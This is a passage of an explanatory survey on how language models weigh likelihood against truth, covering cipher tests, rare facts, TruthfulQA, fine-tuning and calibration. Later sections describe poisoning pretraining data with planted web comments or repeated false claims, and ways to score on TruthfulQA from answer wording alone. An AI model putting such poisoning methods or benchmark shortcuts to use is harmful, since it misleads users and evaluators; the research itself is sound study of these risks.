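The first factor on the right is how well the output fits the cipher, and the second is how common the output is. In one test, the hidden sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Suppose "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" in this sentence before considering the cipher. If the model's decoding favours "owl" by only 100 to 1, "own" is still 10 times as likely. If a better model's decoding favours "owl" by 10,000 to 1, "owl" is 10 times as likely. On this account, a model that decodes better should be less influenced by how familiar the text is, even if its prior probabilities stay the same.

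The mistakes fit this explanation. McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences and changed one word in each, and GPT-4 restored the likely word more often than it gave the correct one. With a shift of 10, which is much rarer in web text than 13, its answers sometimes had almost nothing to do with the input, and one was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

The frequency of the task mattered too. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which appears about 150 times less often in web text. With lists of numbers, it got 82% right in ascending order and 80% in descending order, and these two orders appear about equally often in web text. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 did worse on reverse alphabetical order simply because reversing an order is harder.

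### What reasoning models change

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The model decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but its gap between likely and unlikely sentences was larger, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the right answer was unlikely.

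Task frequency affected o1-preview much less, and it did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the five tasks. A difference reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". Forming acronyms from second rather than first letters hardly changed its accuracy (99.9% against 100%), but took far more reasoning tokens.

Other cipher tests found similar effects. In Musawi and Lu's *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded all 25 ordinary English texts in which each letter had been shifted three places, but only 7 of 25 texts made of nonsense words. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised the coded forms of common words, though a preference for likely output would produce the same pattern. In *CipherBank* (2025), models often replaced a word with a synonym, which suggests that they decoded part of the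 text and guessed the rest from its meaning. When the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, Claude 3.5's score fell from 59 to 25 and o1-mini's from 24 to 6.

More recent models make far fewer errors on simple tasks of this kind. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test in which six models were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a high level of reasoning. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. The test did not compare common answers with rare ones, so we can't tell from it whether models still prefer common answers, but they made few errors that such a preference could have caused.

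Models can also follow instructions that go against almost everything in their training text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave several models the rules of fictional languages without any examples of the output. The rules combined features that are rare or absent in real languages, so the correct output would be very unlikely in ordinary text. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. But performance varied widely between models, and familiar patterns still strongly influenced what they wrote.

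### Facts that few texts mention

A cipher prompt contains all the evidence the model needs, but the evidence for a question of fact usually has to come from training. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) measures the amount of this evidence by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models were more accurate on questions with more such documents, across several sets of questions and models with up to 176 billion parameters. The study also found evidence that this relationship was causal.

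If a model has learned little about a particular case, it answers from general patterns. Asked for the birthplace of an obscure French painter, its best guess may be "Paris", because many French painters were born there. The true answer, a village that appears in two documents, can have a very low probability even though nothing in the training text contradicts it.

Later work found the same weakness elsewhere. *CoLoTa* (2025), a set of reasoning questions about little-known people and things, cites two further studies in which models were worse at recalling rare facts, and another in which models with strong coding skills did worse on tasks with infrequent labels. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that common evaluation methods obscure such failures. An average score can easily do this. If nine out of ten test questions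 are about common facts, a model that gets 95% of those and 30% of the rare ones right will score 88.5%.

Larger models learn more rare facts, but the 2022 study estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text. Retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, made accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in the training text. Reasoning is less likely to help with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out.

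### Known falsehoods and invented names

A model can assign a higher likelihood to a false statement about familiar things than to a statement about things absent from its training data. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of statement in 21 open models. Some were true ("The city of Surat is located in India") and some false ("The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic"). Others came from fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, or used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

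The researchers measured the probability of the last part of each statement, such as the name of the country. On average, true statements ranked highest, followed by false, fictional and invented ones. Truth made a difference among statements about real things, but a cut-off that excluded only the invented statements would also accept the false ones. The ranking is partly unsurprising, since a name that nobody has used before is likely to get a low probability. The ranking also doesn't show how large the differences were.

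Dies and colleagues then tested how easily models stop accepting true statements. They gave each model 100 statements, presented as true, that either came from fiction or used invented names or words, and then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. For city locations, statements with invented names led the typical model to stop accepting just over half of the true statements it had previously accepted, compared with 27% for statements from fiction. For word definitions, the figure was 49% or 67% with invented words, depending on how the researchers had built them, and 34% with fiction.

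Unfamiliar material made judgements about real facts less stable. The true statements that models abandoned were often about rare or technical things, and 15 of the 21 models showed this pattern for rare or obscure concepts. This is an association, and familiarity is only one possible cause. The researchers counted "neither true nor false" as abandoning a statement, so some models may have learned from 100 lines of nonsense that "neither" was the expected reply. When the researchers instead relabelled the statements used to train probes on the models' activations, the changes were much smaller, below 8% in every subject.

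### When the prompt contradicts what the model expects

If models lean towards familiar statements, they might correct unfamiliar data that a user asks them to report. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, using facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, such as battles and singers. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real names, places or dates, and fictional versions with made-up ones. They then asked nine open models to turn the data into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

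Another model, Kimi K3, rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each text reported its data. Counterfactual data lowered the average rating by only 0.049 and fictional data by 0.030. Even these small differences may partly come from the judge, because on a sample that people also rated, Kimi K3 scored texts with factual data 0.35 points higher than people did, but texts with counterfactual data only 0.16 points higher. With a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, counterfactual data lowered the rating by 0.177, but that judge agreed less well with the human ratings.

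In some cases, memory clearly overrode the prompt. Given data that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album because the singer had not yet been born. Telling models to treat the data as authoritative hardly changed the average rating, but the rating had little room to improve.

One objection is that the models may not have detected that the data were false. The best model correctly sorted only 54% of the inputs into factual, counterfactual and fictional, where guessing would get about 33%. Kochelka and colleagues therefore also compared ratings by how each model had classified the data. The large models averaged 4.94 on data they classified as factual and 4.92 on data they classified as counterfactual. The small models had a wider gap, with averages of 3.88 and 3.44, but they classified the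 data little better than chance, so the gap is weak evidence that treating the data as false caused their mistakes.

Bayes' rule can explain the contrast with the cipher tests. A date written in the prompt is very strong evidence about which date to copy, so it can outweigh a strong expectation. A coded word gives weaker evidence to a model that decodes badly, so the model produces the familiar word more often.

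## Why do some falsehoods survive training on text?

The likeliest answer can be true even when most of what people write is wrong, because people who make mistakes independently tend to make different ones. Suppose 100 web pages give the year of a battle. Forty give the right year, and the other 60 are spread evenly over 20 wrong years. A model that matched these frequencies would give the right year a probability of 0.40 and each wrong year 0.03. Its likeliest answer would be right, even though the wrong years would have a combined probability of 0.60. If the 60 mistaken pages had all copied one error, that wrong year would have a probability of 0.60 and would be the model's likeliest answer.

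Training might also favour true answers even where errors are just as common, because true answers to related problems follow from a few shared rules, such as those of algebra, that a model can learn. Independent errors share no such rules. True answers might lose this advantage if the errors also followed a rule.

### Random errors and consistent errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this idea by training small models from scratch on text that solved every mathematical problem twice, once correctly and once wrongly. The 5,000 problems covered arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. One was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In one version of the training text, each wrong solution contained a random error, which might lead to an answer of 2x + 11. In another, all the wrong solutions to a type of problem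 followed the same false rule. For example, multiplying only the first term in the brackets turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, so the final answer becomes 2x + 5.

One test compares the probabilities a model gives to the correct solution and to the wrong one from the training text. When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a higher average probability per token in 87.4% of pairs. But a model can do this without giving correct solutions more probability overall. Suppose a problem has ten possible errors, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are correct but not which error belongs to which problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any single error, but only as likely as all the errors combined. With more possible errors, this ratio grows even if their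 combined probability stays the same.

Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written, an average of 12 per problem, and added up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + Σ P(possible wrong solution)]

In the example, this gives 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% however many errors are possible, so a model that scores higher favours the correct solution.

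| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won | Random errors: share against the one error in the text | Random errors: share against all possible errors | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, nine points above its frequency. This advantage looked three times as large when the correct solution was compared with a single error. When the errors consistently followed one false rule, the correct solution had no advantage. Its share was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. When the two solutions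 had the same length, its share was 49.3%.

A weak model gives some probability to many solutions that never occurred in its training text, and the sum includes all of them, so the low shares in the smaller models do not mean that those models favored errors. To estimate the size of this effect, Krestnikov trained models on problems with no wrong solutions, where the correct solution's share should be 100%. It was 99.7% in the largest model but only 64.1% in the smallest.

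On a second collection of problems, the 86-million-parameter models gave nearly the same result, 59.4%, and there the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters. But the preference doesn't seem to keep growing with model size. In a further experiment, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave correct solutions to new problems a share of 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors, with no upward trend. Against a consistent false rule, the share stayed within one percentage point of 50%.

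Frequency mattered more than this modest preference. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they favoured it in 90%. Random errors had much less influence, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, frequency alone would give the correct one 20%, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1%. Even if the four errors had split all of the remaining 63.9% equally, each would have had only about 16%.

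A model therefore writes correct answers more often when the errors in its training text are random than when they are consistent, whether or not it has any preference for truth. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions by always choosing the most likely next token, they were right 52.8% of the time after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. The higher accuracy helps anyone who only needs the right answer. But reading the model's probability as a judgement of truth could be misleading, because the correct answer may be more probable than each wrong one only because there are many different wrong answers.

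Krestnikov also altered paragraphs from Wikipedia by replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Consistent falsehoods did as well as the truth in ordinary prose too, at least when both were equally common.

### The failed compression tests

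One explanation for these results comes from data compression. A good predictor of text can also compress it, because a text to which it assigns probability p needs only about −log₂ p bits. A single false rule takes little space to describe, but thousands of random errors have to be stored one by one. If training favours the shortest description, a false system with a longer description should lose more probability. Krestnikov designed two experiments to show this effect, but neither of them showed it.

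The first gave each type of problem several false rules instead of one, and picked among them at random. In the smallest models, going from one false rule to two raised the percentage of pairs won by the correct solution from 47.0% to 79.1%. This jump was the main evidence for the compression account in an earlier version of the paper. But the correct solution's share of the probability, measured against all possible errors, barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the models had only divided the same probability between two wrong answers. With ten rules, the correct solution won 90.1% of pairs, but its share was 38.7%.

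The second experiment varied how much information one false rule needed. The rule added a number from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers to the result of the first multiplication. As the table grew, the correct solution's share against the single error in the training text rose from 55.6% to 71.8% in the largest models. Its share against all the errors that the table allowed was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the four table sizes, so a longer description did not put the false rule at a greater disadvantage.

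This experiment also produced an exception to the main finding, evidence that consistency is not always enough to protect a falsehood. With only one number in the table, the rule always adds the same amount, so it is as consistent as a false rule can be. Yet the correct solution scored 55.6% against it in the largest models and 62.6% in the smallest. This may be partly because the rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

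A final experiment suggests that an error's survival depends on whether a model can predict it from the problem. Krestnikov kept a table of ten numbers and varied the method of choosing among them in the training text. When the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, which the models could learn, the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%. When it depended on two or three digits, which was harder to learn, the share was 48% to 49%. For random errors, it was about 55%.

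In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution still held about 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the false rule produced, so the results don't show that the models had come to prefer that rule. Much of the lost probability had gone to other wrong answers, and the models may just have been less certain of the correct one. All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the evidence comes from artificial mathematics.

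### Popular misconceptions

Many popular misconceptions are more like a consistent false rule than a random mistake, because many people write the same wrong thing. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under a model's training text, and contrasted it with an ordinary failure to learn. When they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered "14812", and a model that learned more from its training text should make fewer such mistakes. But GPT-3 also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, and a model that imitates human writing better might repeat that claim more often.

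TruthfulQA measures this with 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about which questions worked to write another 380, without testing these on the model.

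The best result came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt about a professor who avoids common myths. The model was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

The prompt had a large effect. The same model was truthful on 20.4% of the questions with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, and on 12.5% with examples in the style of a conspiracy theorist. How likely a falsehood is depends on the prompt, because the prompt is evidence about what sort of writer produced the text. But most of the gain from the professor prompt came from answers that avoided the question. The proportion of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

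Larger models were generally less truthful. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-3's truthfulness fell from 37.0% at 350 million parameters to 20.4% at 175 billion. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version replied that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The smallest model often gave empty answers like this one, and larger models mostly replaced them with false ones. The proportion of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size, from 14.2% to 18.2%.

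Lin and colleagues had selected many questions because GPT-3 failed them, so the errors might have come from odd phrasing instead of popular belief. They checked this by changing one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these control questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. GPT-Neo/J, a family of models that was not used to select the questions, also became less truthful with size.

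GPT-3's average truth score also fell on the 380 questions that nobody had tested on it beforehand, from 0.378 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the smallest version to 0.284 in the largest. Together these checks make odd phrasing an unlikely explanation. They are weaker evidence that the models were repeating their training text, because Lin and colleagues inferred this from the answers and did not count how often the false claims appeared in the text. Lin and colleagues also acknowledged that the questions might share some difficulty of meaning that rewording would not remove.

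### Passing the test without the question

TruthfulQA describes models from 2021, and its scores have since become harder to interpret. Many researchers used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer and several false ones. Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on this version without seeing the questions.

The tree combines two rules. The first discards any answer that implies another one on the list, because only one can be correct. For example, if Jesus turned water into wine, then water can be turned into wine, so when both claims are listed, the first cannot be the only correct answer. The second rule picks the answer least like the others, since the false answers are often similar to each other. The tree then uses whichever rule leaves fewer options and guesses among them. When Turner had a Gemini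 model apply the rules, it got 66.6% right, where random guessing would get 22.4%.

These tricks work only when all the options are shown together. Lin and colleagues originally prevented them by computing the probability of each answer separately, but later testers often listed the options in the prompt. In January 2025, the benchmark's creators released a binary version, which pairs one true answer with one false answer and keeps the two similar in length and format where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, and the creators took this as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This is weak evidence, because guessing gets 50% on the binary version and much less on the original. The close correlation between models' scores on the two versions is more useful evidence.

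The same comparison now gave the opposite result to the one from 2021. The highest-scoring models were often the most capable overall, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Base models' scores also seemed to improve with size. Post-training appears to explain part of the change, since base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability. The questions have also been public since 2021, so the answers may have been in newer models' training data.

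Even in the binary version, style alone can reveal whether some answers are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on six surface features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its words are. Without access to the questions, the classifier distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy of 68.9% and an AUROC of 0.715.

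Counting negations helped the classifier most, and without this feature its accuracy fell to 62.5%. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the right reply to a myth is often "no". They removed the pairs that most revealed the right answer, and on the remaining 476 of the 790 the classifier's AUROC was 0.528, close to chance. The problem is worse in other benchmarks. In HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, and a classifier using the same six features has an AUROC of 0.973.

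Namjoo and colleagues also cite a result from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), in which a small language model reached 83% on the binary TruthfulQA after training on the answers alone. The paper finds that many popular multiple-choice questions can be answered from the choices alone. Some of that 83% is legitimate, because an answer such as "The US government caused 9/11" is recognisably false without the question. These audits show that a model could exploit shortcuts in the answers, but not that the leading models do. Even so, they make a high multiple-choice score poor evidence that a model resists misconceptions when it writes freely.

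### Answers that the question makes likelier

Some false answers are likely partly because they are common in every context. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, tried to correct for this by favouring the answer whose probability rises most once the model sees the question. Each answer r to a question q gets the score:

score = P(r | q) ÷ P(r | "?")

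This is Holtzman and colleagues' correction for competing wordings, with a lone question mark as the generic prompt, but the idea behind it comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for rewarding honest answers in surveys. That method pays people more for an answer that turns out to be more common than respondents predicted, which gives someone with unusual knowledge a reason to report it.

Goel's example is the question of which Dutch city hosts the government's headquarters. Suppose a model gives Amsterdam a probability of 0.5 after this question and The Hague 0.3. After a vaguer question about some city in the Netherlands, it gives Amsterdam 0.4 and The Hague 0.02. Amsterdam is 1.25 times as likely after the specific question as after the vague one, and The Hague is 15 times as likely, so the method correctly picks The Hague.

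Goel tested seven base models from the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 families by picking each model's likeliest answer from the original TruthfulQA answer lists. About 46% of the listed answers were true, and picking any of them counted as correct. All seven models scored below that percentage.

| Model | Likeliest answer | Highest average per token | Surprisingly likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 42% | 40% | 51% |
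| GPT-2, largest | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

The first column suggests that raw likelihood did lean towards falsehoods on these questions. The last column is better for every model, by up to 24 percentage points, and GPT-2 no longer gets worse with size. But for the LLaMA-2 models, averaging the log probability over the tokens gives most of the same gain, so much of their original problem may have come from the true answers being longer rather than from misconceptions. Averaging did not help GPT-2, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

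With LLaMA-2 7B, the method corrected the answers to 313 questions but also made 120 right answers wrong. Accuracy fell from 86% to 29% on logical falsehoods, such as whether all real numbers are real numbers, and from 75% to 8% on questions in the "misinformation" category. Goel notes that in many of the categories where the method did worse, the only right answer was "I have no comment". A particular question does little to raise the likelihood of a reply that suits almost any question, so the method penalises such replies even when the model should decline to answer.

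On two tests of everyday reasoning, the method usually improved accuracy or left it unchanged, so its gains on TruthfulQA did not come from just preferring unlikely answers. It is still limited against popular errors because it corrects for answers that are common regardless of the question, while many misconceptions are specific to one question. People write about Eden and apples together, so a model gives "an apple" a much higher probability after a question about which fruit Adam and Eve ate than after a lone question mark. That increase raises the answer's score, just as it would for a true answer.

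### Planted falsehoods

People can also write falsehoods in the hope that language models will learn them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a simulation, without posting on real sites, to study whether comments that outsiders leave on web pages could end up in training data. They estimated that planted comments could get through collection and filtering on about 0.13% of web pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large open training collection.

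Researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included planted praise for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When one token in 10,000 was planted, the largest base model gave a higher probability to statements favouring the chosen company in 71.2% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without the planted text. Larger base models were no more resistant than smaller ones. But after instruction tuning on clean data, the largest model's figure fell to 54.6%, compared with 51.3% for a model that had never seen the planted text.

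The planted comments all pushed in the same direction, so this result fits Krestnikov's finding that consistent errors survive training. It also shows that a large change in a base model's probabilities may mostly disappear before anyone uses the model as a chatbot. However, most of the planted claims were comparisons or matters of taste, so the experiment provides less evidence about factual falsehoods. Graf and colleagues also did not test models of commercial size.

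A planted falsehood can dominate a model's answers to a direct question but have little effect on its other answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on text that repeated false statements about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", 1,000 times each. When they compared the probabilities the models assigned to the true and false capitals, the false one was more probable in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

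They also used the models in a guessing game with eight city cards, including the true and the planted capital. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, without seeing all eight cards, and a fixed rule turned its answers into a choice of card. The models chose the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements did. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, preferred the planted capital in 99.4% of direct comparisons but chose it in 2.8% of games. Its accuracy in the game fell by more than 2.8 percentage points, from 95.8% to 88.4%, because mixed answers often pointed to a third city.

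When trained on half as many false statements, a small Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, counting each country once per training run. Yet those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which the model switched from the correct choice to the planted one. In these cases, the true capital's average lead per token had shrunk from a factor of about 100 million to about 1.2. A test that records only which answer is likelier would have missed nearly all of this change, because the true capital was still ahead.

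Tian and Rizoiu then tested a false claim that had circulated in the real world. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained versions of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected posts, or neutral text, then asked each model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

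The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the misleading posts, compared with three after training on the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered prompts that never mentioned arson. The count ranged from two to eight out of 12 answers across training runs. Models kept making the claim even when they no longer gave the inflated figure of 183, so a fact-checker who looked only for that number would have missed the false claim. The wording of the posts led models to make the claim even when the researchers changed the figure in the posts to 24.

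Recent evidence on chatbots that people use is more reassuring. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested popular chatbots with questions based on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots mostly debunked them (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled the monastery in June 2026, and every chatbot caught the error.

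The models' training text probably contained little about such a recent event, so this question tested how the chatbots handled a false premise and any web pages they consulted, more than which falsehoods they had learned. Huo also reported that the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

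## What does fine-tuning do to the match between confidence and truth?

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows calibration plots for the model before and after post-training. Each plot groups answers by confidence and shows how often the answers in each group were right, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and used the probabilities of the answer letters as its confidence. The base model followed the diagonal almost exactly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as large.

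Few developers have published such a comparison since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of what we know about later models comes from outside researchers, who usually study open models.

### How a reward changes probabilities

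OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then practises writing responses that get a high score from the reward model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the earlier probabilities, so training maximises:

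average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets how much it costs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the probabilities that a model would end up with if training worked perfectly:

new P(text) ∝ old P(text) × exp(reward ÷ β)

Suppose the model gives one answer to a question a probability of 60% and the only other answer 40%. The reward model scores one of them a point higher than the other, and β is 0.2. Since exp(1 ÷ 0.2) is about 148, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by 148. Its probability rises to 99.6% if it started at 60%, and to 99.0% if it started at 40%. The result is nearly the same in both cases, whether or not the higher-scoring answer is true.

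Whether an answer is true can affect the shift only through the reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old probability as the prior and exp(reward ÷ β) as the evidence. This suggests a way to judge whether a shift is too large. If people prefer the true answer to the false one three times out of four, their preference should triple the odds of the answer they prefer, raising the first answer from 60% to 82%, or the second from 40% to 67%. A factor of 148 would be right only if people chose the true answer 148 times for every time they chose the false one. The method doesn't set β according to how reliable people are, and they may also prefer a response because it sounds assertive.

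With no penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Real training moves toward this point but stops well short of it. The further it goes, the less the token probabilities reflect how uncertain the base model was.

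### Rewards for right answers

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward then depends on truth, at least on the training problems. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses the formula to show that, as β shrinks towards zero, the ideal model approaches the base model with every wrong output removed. In one example, a base model gives three right outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones 0.25 each. The ideal model gives the right outputs 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps their relative odds, and the wrong ones 0.

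Dymetman argues that real training tends to miss this target. A language model usually can't represent the ideal probabilities exactly, so training can only approximate them. When β is small, training gives far more weight to the share of outputs that are right than to the relative odds of those right outputs. He compares two imperfect candidates. The first is right 93% of the time and stays close to the ideal proportions. The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. For a small enough β, training favors the second. This would explain why several groups have reported that reinforcement learning makes a single attempt at a problem more accurate but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, sometimes to below the base model's level.

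Concentrating on a right answer does not harm calibration on that problem, but calibration suffers when the model starts doing the same on problems it gets wrong. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy rose by less, and the part of its calibration error that came from overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

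Some of this miscalibration may come from the training algorithm. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes that involve chance. The reward was the log of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the model predicts the true probability. Models trained with GRPO were still highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO and RLOO were well calibrated. The paper traces the difference to GRPO's division of each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, a step developers could leave out.

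### Falling entropy

Rewards that have little to do with truth can also concentrate a model's probabilities. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to imitate good responses, and then applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward model that rated responses to general requests. Tomihari measured the entropy of the first token of each response, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one token is certain. The entropy fell with every round of reinforcement learning.

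His explanation starts with the numbers a model uses to represent the text so far. These were similar even for unrelated texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. A change that makes a token more likely after one text therefore tends to make it more likely after others. The tokens rewarded during training are sampled from the model itself, and most of them already had a high probability, so positive rewards tend to make likely tokens even more likely. Consistent with this, average entropy was 1.52 after a round of training on high-reward data and 2.44 after a round on low-reward data.

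The increase in confidence that Tomihari describes is about how to begin a response. One of his prompts, for example, asks for a short description of two children playing with a ball on a beach, which could start well in many ways. The experiment shows that the likelihood of texts changed, but it doesn't test whether the model became more confident that a claim was true.

### Does the judgement of truth change too?

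The same doubt applies to the GPT-4 plots because, as Wagner and Abend point out, the probability that a post-trained model gives an answer may not be its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. To find out whether post-training has changed that estimate too, we have to prompt the model for it.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models. They first used the same measure as the GPT-4 plots, the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt they used for the base model and once with its chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's. With the plain prompt, the post-trained models were on average 3.7 percentage points more accurate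 than the base models, but their ECE was 13.1 points higher. The chat template added another 2.7 points, so the conversational format accounts for only a small part of the increase in ECE.

They then asked the models directly how likely each of the four options was to be right. One method was to measure P(True), the probability of the reply "true", and another was to ask for a percentage. The table gives the ECE for the base models and for the post-trained models with their chat template.

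| Model | P(True), base | P(True), post-trained | Percentage, base | Percentage, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
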